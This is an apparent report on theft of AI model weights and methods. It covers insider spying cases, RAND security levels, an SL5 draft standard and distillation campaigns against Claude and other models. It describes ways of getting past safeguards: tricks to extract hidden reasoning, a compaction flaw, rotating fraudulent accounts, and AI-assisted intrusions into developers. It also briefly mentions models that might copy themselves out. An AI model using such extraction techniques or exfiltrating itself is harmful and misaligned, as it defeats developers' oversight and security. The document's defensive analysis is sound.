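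Alfozan faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). That leaves open whether any methods leaked, because the recorder's contents were encrypted. A discussion of unpublished research could have been valuable to a rival even without the weights.

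The evidence of a link to the Saudi state is suggestive but disputed. Arguing against bail in October, prosecutors cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also claimed, 凤凰网 reports, that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them a different flight. The defence replied that the man who booked the flight was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government.

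### Private gain or a state's orders

An older case involving Twitter has stronger evidence of a state's involvement. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice charged two Twitter employees with giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. It also accused one of them, Abouammo, of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. Prosecutors could therefore point to officials who received the information and to one who made payments. But the employees allegedly passed on user data, so the case is evidence that states recruit insiders at technology companies, but only indirect evidence that they do so to obtain AI methods.

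Neither the Google case nor the OpenAI case has established that a state directed an insider. Ding's theft has been proved, subject to appeal, and the best-supported motive is his own business. Nothing has yet been proved in Alfozan's case.

The thief's motive may make little difference to the company that loses its methods. An engineer hoping to get rich could take the same know-how to a rival country as a spy would. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* similarly points out that Google's material is gone whichever law applies.

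A thief's motive helps predict what they will take. An opportunist takes what their job gives them access to and what might help their own plans, in Ding's case data-centre designs. An intelligence service can start with the secret it wants, such as the training recipe for an unreleased model, then look for someone who knows it.

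## Protecting weights and methods from spies

A developer that fears an opportunist like Linwei Ding needs fewer defences than one that expects an intelligence service to target a particular secret. RAND therefore matches each of its five attacker classes with a *security level* (SL), the protection a developer would need to stop an operation of that class. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes the measures for SL1 to SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later defined five *insight security levels* (ISL) for protecting methods, based on the same attacker classes.

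In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for the highest level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. For weights at level 5, the table uses their draft.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions to protect weights (SL) | Main additions to protect methods (ISL) |
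|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Industry best practice and the first compartments |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people | Formal classification of information, divided networks, an insider-threat programme |
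| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection, more secure chips, two people present at all times | The same measures with the strictest compartments |

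RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically carry out the attack it blocks. The lists are experts' estimates of the minimum, not a compliance test, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a company's level.

Security level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker may be an employee, may have a zero-day, or may have studied the system for longer than its builders did. It therefore needs two independent layers of security, so that a single unknown flaw doesn't expose the weights.

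### How the main protections work

A developer can't guard copies it has lost track of, so RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored servers. It also recommends giving fewer people access to them. At SL3, even authorised staff work with the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult. This is practical because most work on a model doesn't require anyone to read the whole file. Engineers also keep the code that handles the weights short and simple, because any extra line could contain a flaw.

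At SL5, any critical operation on the most sensitive weights needs the approval of two people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither half works without the other. A spy would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and deceive the other. Deception may be easier if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit. At Google, after all, a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China.

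**Limits on outgoing data.** SL4 adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A hacker who takes over the software can't switch off the limit, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. At 100 megabytes a day, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 55 years. Stealing a copy compressed 16-fold would take almost three and a half years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

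But the model's answers also count toward the limit. At four bytes per token, 100 megabytes is 25 million tokens. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces more than 4 million a day, so six agents working around the clock would use up the allowance in a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers, or moving the systems that need the most data inside the boundary where the limit applies. They don't recommend a specific limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. They also concede that the method fails if the model isn't much larger than the output it has to send.

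An upload limit does almost nothing for methods, because they take up so little space.

**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them. Confidential computing moves the decryption inside a protected part of the chip:

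1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where the rest of the computer can't read it.
2. At start-up, the chip checks that its own software has a valid signature and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record, so that a distant server can confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved software. Engineers call this *attestation*.
4. The server then sends the encrypted weights, which the chip decrypts only in memory closed to the rest of the machine.
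5. The chip encrypts its results before anything else can read them.

This would stop the thief in Brown and colleagues' calculations, who controls a server and reads the unencrypted weights from it. Chips are not yet that secure. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial products are not designed to guard against physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone.

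**Hardware that never releases the weights.** A sealed module could go further. It would accept prompts and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights, and it could erase its contents if someone tried to open it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. Neither made the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security tools came first. These rankings make sense if secure hardware is valuable but slow and expensive to develop.

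**Supply-chain checks.** Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every protection that depends on it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works much better against widespread tampering than against a few altered chips. If a spy altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the developer inspected 1,000 at random, the developer would have only about a 10% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Developers can also pass data through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

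### The 2026 draft for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues plan for OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker. They assume the developer is close to automating AI research, so its best models are worth more for internal research than for serving customers. They want the developer to protect those models, the research and software behind them, and the data going in and out. They also treat AI models that might try to copy themselves out as a threat, but the first draft has no measures specifically against them.

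The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines on that network that run only tested and signed code. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Researchers, and AI models doing research, would run their experiments elsewhere on the network. Because the public couldn't reach the network, the developer couldn't sell access to models running on it.

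Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any data above the upload limit has to travel on an encrypted drive. That could rule out training a single model across several data centres, which would need to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

They chose drives because they aren't sure that even a doubly encrypted long-distance link can withstand an attack by a top state. That doubt has looked more reasonable since the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that mathematical discoveries by AI companies could weaken some existing encryption. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that US authorities saw no immediate or widespread threat, but that one worry is that spies will collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Weights are a poorer target for this than diplomatic secrets because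 a model loses much of its value within a few years, though a research plan might stay useful for longer.

The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with soundproof walls, pairs of interlocking doors, and no phones, cameras or microphones. Spies can extract information from the faint radio signals that computers give off, so the machines in an enclave would sit in shielded racks that weaken those signals by a factor of 10 billion. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter unescorted, and always in groups of at least two. The recorder that OpenAI staff found behind a television would have been much harder to plant in such a room.

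Developers would recheck staff every 13 to 18 months, using a private version of the US government's background form. But a company can't search government records the way an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest countries. They are also unsure how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, and whether developers can monitor staff closely enough under state privacy laws such as California's.

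The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Some of the work has to begin years earlier. Chipmakers must design security features into a chip before making it, so developers need to request them well before they buy. Shielded buildings and a vetting programme also take a long time to set up. The draft concentrates on these slow items, which a developer could not add quickly once a model turned out to need them.

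### Why compartments slow research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect methods. Each person and computer gets only the part of a secret needed for a particular job. One team might know how the developer filters its training data and another how it runs reinforcement learning, while only a few managers know how everything fits together. The compartments become stricter at each level from ISL2 to ISL5.

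Reducing the number of people who know the whole secret makes a complete leak less likely. Suppose 200 people know a complete training recipe, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 63%. With 20 people, it is about 10%.

Engineers can often work with a model through an interface without reading its weights, but researchers have to know a method to use it. Protecting methods therefore requires restricting conversations, documents and shared code. With these restrictions, a researcher whose training run is failing can't ask the whole company whether anyone has seen the problem, and two teams may repeat the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes.

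Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden, and that a company could probably reach ISL3 without becoming unrecognisable. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how it operates, with restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and some of the measures at these levels might be impossible without government help.

A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and methods at the same level. It might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. But it can't neglect the weights to concentrate on methods, because a thief can learn some of the methods from a stolen model.

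### Where the leading developers stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Zougkalas (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, says the information about the ratings came from two people who knew the results. Level 3 would mean the companies can withstand attacks by criminal gangs but not by a determined state.

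*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the replies. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to.

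Anthropic's objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, because outside reviewers could miss both defences and weaknesses. It matters less when the concern is state spies. According to Faisal, Anthropic's own August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to protect against them and that it is investing heavily to reach it. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

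Developers' public commitments to secure their model weights mostly don't cover theft by foreign governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers promise to protect their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Developers do seem to be preparing for spies, however. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

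Several intrusions in 2026 tested parts of these defences. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 because they let a company find its flaws before a spy does. Still, the break-in took three people, far fewer than the ten professionals RAND had in mind for a typical OC3 operation.

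In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports both accounts.

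The intrusion is poor evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights, which should be on separate systems. It is more worrying for methods, because staff discuss their work in internal messages and a spy could use salary records to decide whom to try to bribe.

Another case involved unauthorized use of models, with no theft of weights or other files. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models that were off limits to them, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

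### Are the highest levels worth it?

According to the Safety Report, developers will probably need to invest substantially in hardware, software, staff and buildings to improve security, though a coordinated effort could bring some of the improvements fairly quickly. Reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, according to a rough guess in *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The summary also raises a real incentive problem, because the company pays for the security while much of the benefit goes to the public.

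Stricter security may hurt a developer more by slowing its research than by adding expense. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and stricter security would slow its research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. Even if a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points to make up for the delay. With a two-month lead, it would have to cut the chance by at least 60 points. So a company with a narrow lead could reasonably decide on competitive grounds not to adopt ISL4.

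That calculation covers only the race between developers. Stolen weights could also cause harm outside that race, because a criminal or hostile government could run them without the developer's safeguards. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, this risk is a much stronger reason for SL4 or SL5 than protecting a commercial lead. The risk comes mainly from stolen weights, since a thief who has only the methods still needs to train a model.

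Sceptics may also doubt that anyone can keep model weights from the most capable states while thousands of machines are using them. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It also notes that a commercial model has to be available online almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

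This is a good argument against promising certainty, and Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. It is a weaker argument for staying at level 3. A machine can use the weights without releasing a copy, and an upload limit still works after a hacker has got in. Even a top cyber power can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so forcing it to use one makes theft much less likely. The doubt is strongest for models sold to the public. A developer could sensibly keep its unreleased models on an isolated network and accept weaker protection for those it sells.

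Finally, the higher insight levels harm open research by limiting the exchange of ideas between companies and universities, because conference talks and casual conversations are among the leaks they are meant to prevent. The levels don't restrict researchers who work on open models, since nobody needs to secure copies of a model whose weights are already public.

Safety research could suffer too. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so the SL5 draft would require them to work inside an enclave. They couldn't run even short pieces of new code there until someone had tested and signed them. Outside researchers would also need vetting or a constant escort, and some would probably settle for studying a weaker model.

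## Copying a model by collecting its answers

A rival can train its own model on the answers a developer's model produces, which it can buy or get under false names. Keeping the weights in an enclave, splitting methods among compartments, vetting staff and encrypting storage don't prevent this, because the developer still has to send customers the answers they pay for, and the rival never touches the developer's files.

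### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer goes through three steps.

1. It chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming tasks or instructions for an agent.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, usually throwing out any that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
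3. It trains the student to reproduce the saved answers, token by token, in the same way that models learn from ordinary text.

What the student can learn from each answer depends on how much the teacher reveals. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Call the teacher's probability for a token *p(w)* and the student's *q(w)*. At each position in the answer, training tries to make one of these losses as small as possible:

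- with the teacher's full probabilities: −Σ p(w) × log q(w), added up over every token *w* in the vocabulary
- with text alone: −log q(w*), where *w** is the token that the teacher actually wrote

Suppose the teacher would continue "The patient should drink" with "water" 60% of the time, "fluids" 30% and "tea" 10%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets all three numbers at once. Each sentence the teacher writes contains only one of the words, so a student trained on the text alone needs many similar sentences to learn the split. The text-only loss, averaged over everything the teacher might write, equals the full-probability loss, so with enough text the student approaches the same result, but more slowly.

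Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised training on the teacher's probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and developers still use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Rivals mostly have to work from text, because commercial services don't return the full list of probabilities. Even if they did, the lists usually wouldn't match, because two companies' models usually divide text into different tokens.

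The most valuable text to collect is the reasoning that current models write before they answer. A student model trained only on 17 × 24 = 408 has one number to imitate. If the training text also shows that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student can learn a procedure that works for other numbers. On a hard programming task, the reasoning also includes the teacher model's failed attempts and how it detected them, which the finished program leaves out.

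Anthropic tested how much hiding the reasoning of its Claude models matters. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, so it failed about 44% more often. The difference shows what a developer gains by hiding the reasoning, but not how much of either score came from training on Claude's output, which depends on how good the student was beforehand.

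A rival can also have the teacher score the student's attempts at problems and use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own mistakes as well as from the teacher's examples.

### Recovering the actual numbers

Distillation produces a model that behaves somewhat like the teacher but has different weights. *Model extraction*, in the strict sense, recovers the teacher's own weights, and researchers first did this on much simpler models.

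In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models that customers could query through cloud services. One kind, logistic regression, multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *P*. The services returned that probability precisely, so an attacker could reverse the conversion:

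log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs *x* and sees *P*, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all. A model with 30 features would take 31 queries. In practice, Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries to copy a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service. They also found that returning only the final label made a service harder to attack, though not safe.

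A large language model has many layers between the prompt and the answer, and its outputs don't give such simple equations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the last layer. That layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to get a score for each token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. By collecting enough scores, the researchers could count the directions to find *h*, then work out the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

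"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. It showed that the hidden dimension, *h*, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The paper estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The last layer can't generate text without the layers beneath it, so the result was more a warning about what services reveal than a way to steal a product. A rival that wants a working model collects the original's answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

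### What the developers have reported

Three American developers made accusations in February 2026. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. It used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and others to get replies to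 political questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Later reports describe much larger campaigns. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba from May to July. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The exchange counts are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

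| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy, so the ranking is rough. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that MiniMax wanted to train on its customers' conversations with those models.

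An exchange with Claude did not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems.

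But a student model may not need very many examples. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported making capable small models by training openly available ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples produced with its R1 model. Anthropic says it saw significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Anthropic is accusing competitors, and it supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from them, so it has an interest in how people interpret these numbers. Outsiders can't inspect its logs, but Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching network addresses and payment patterns, tracing DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and comparing findings with partners who had seen the same activity. None of the three companies it named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

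### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that, since at least late 2024, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges.

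The agencies allege that the companies sent requests to the models through the developers' own services, cloud providers, and resellers that strip out information about the user. The companies also allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers. If a developer blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another.

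The advisory also alleges that DeepSeek used the answers to train R1 and V3, that Alibaba used them to improve its Qwen family, and that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. It links MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4 to the campaigns as well. Z.AI allegedly used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and had taken billions of tokens from them by mid-2026, according to CyberInsider.

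The agencies support these links with lists of models and skills, but no traffic records or sample prompts. They don't explain how they know which answers went into which product. That gap matters because a developer can see who is collecting its answers but not what happens to them afterwards. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, in which case readers have to take the links on trust.

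The DeepSeek entry also contains an error about dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| American models on the DeepSeek list | Released | DeepSeek versions they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
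| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to April 2025 | The updated R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 (trial version in September, final in December 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | The final V3.2 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. The agencies probably meant versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

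DeepSeek kept the V3 name for later versions, so the agencies may have meant the whole family up to the end of 2025. That would explain the list of models but not the stated period, because three of the models came out in August and September. The mismatch looks like careless editing, and it isn't evidence that the campaign never happened. But the advisory can't support the reading that DeepSeek used a dozen American models to build R1, which startled investors in January 2025. Only the older GPT models on the list were available in time.

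The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, though they don't estimate that cost. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

The claim about Kimi K3 was already in dispute when the advisory appeared. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* recounts that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had earlier accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected in July that there was no evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

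Anthropic's September report gives the claim only weak support. It says that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models. Moonshot may still have collected Fable 5 data, but Anthropic, which would know best, hasn't publicly described it taking a significant amount.

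Anthropic and the agencies both name five of the companies. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. Both accounts describe the same unusual trick of asking a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, so they may not be independent, and the overlap would be weaker evidence if they aren't.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Heavy traffic shows that the companies badly want the answers, but not how much of their models' ability comes from those answers. The agencies are more careful about Beijing's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the agencies say only that the government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

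### Is it theft?

Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation itself a legitimate technique. Chinese officials also defended it as standard practice in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reports, and none of the six companies answered its requests for comment. The embassy had earlier said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

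The developers' most straightforward complaint is breach of contract. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit large-scale distillation, and it doesn't sell Claude commercially in China. OpenAI also restricts customers' use of its models' answers to build competing models. A customer who breaks those terms can lose the account or face a lawsuit, but breaking a contract is not usually a crime. When Anthropic made its February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice.

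American developers are also in an awkward position to sue over copying. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. A developer's claim to its model's answers may even be weaker than a novelist's claim to a novel, because American copyright law protects human authorship and the model wrote the answers.

The comparison is less persuasive when a company gets the answers by fraud. Anthropic says resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the purchase, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company collecting the answers knew how its reseller got access.

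Developers encrypt a model's hidden reasoning and don't sell it, so a company that tricks the model into revealing it is doing something close to stealing a trade secret, unlike a company that saves an answer it paid for. Using gpt-oss-20b, one of the models listed as a source for Moonshot, falls well short of theft on any view, because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download and use.

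Anthropic says the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude contained confidential material from the two companies' customers, including working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu. Those customers had chosen a Chinese model and didn't know that an American company was receiving their data.

### Spotting a campaign

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

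The number of exchanges per account is a poor way to detect copying. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A busy coding agent could generate that many for an honest customer. Anthropic once found a reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once, and the same traffic spread across that many accounts would average about 150 exchanges each per day.

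Developers therefore look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. Once Anthropic has found enough links, it tries to attribute the accounts to one organisation and ban them together, because banning them piecemeal achieves little. When Anthropic removed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another.

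Because a campaign may target several developers through several cloud providers, each company sees only part of it. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a payment pattern that reveals a campaign at one company can help expose it at another. Sharing works less well when the company copying a model buys other people's conversations from a reseller. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this kind of purchase an "elusive vector". The developer may see only normal use by the people whose conversations the reseller recorded.

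Developers also try to make their models' answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly worked on hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic stops new customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that surround Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning. It also uses classifiers to block attempts to extract the reasoning.

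Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the resulting drop in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can't count extraction it fails to detect. Distillers can also switch to other models. After Zhipu gave up on Fable, it turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

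These defences also cause problems for honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, which could still mean up to a million in every billion. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited past conversations. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of business from distillers.

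OpenAI's protection also had a flaw, which the security firm Xint reported in October 2026. The flaw was in compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. The researchers' demonstration doesn't establish that any rival had used the flaw.

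In November OpenAI reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that customers pay for those reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders often appears there. A summary may leave that sign out, and the customer might then learn of the problem only after the agent has done damage.

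## What a stolen model or method is worth to a rival

Copying costs less than research, but how much it helps a rival depends on what the rival took, how far behind it was, and what chips, data and engineers it already has. The table compares a model's weights, the methods behind it and a collection of its answers.

| | Weights | Methods | Collected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
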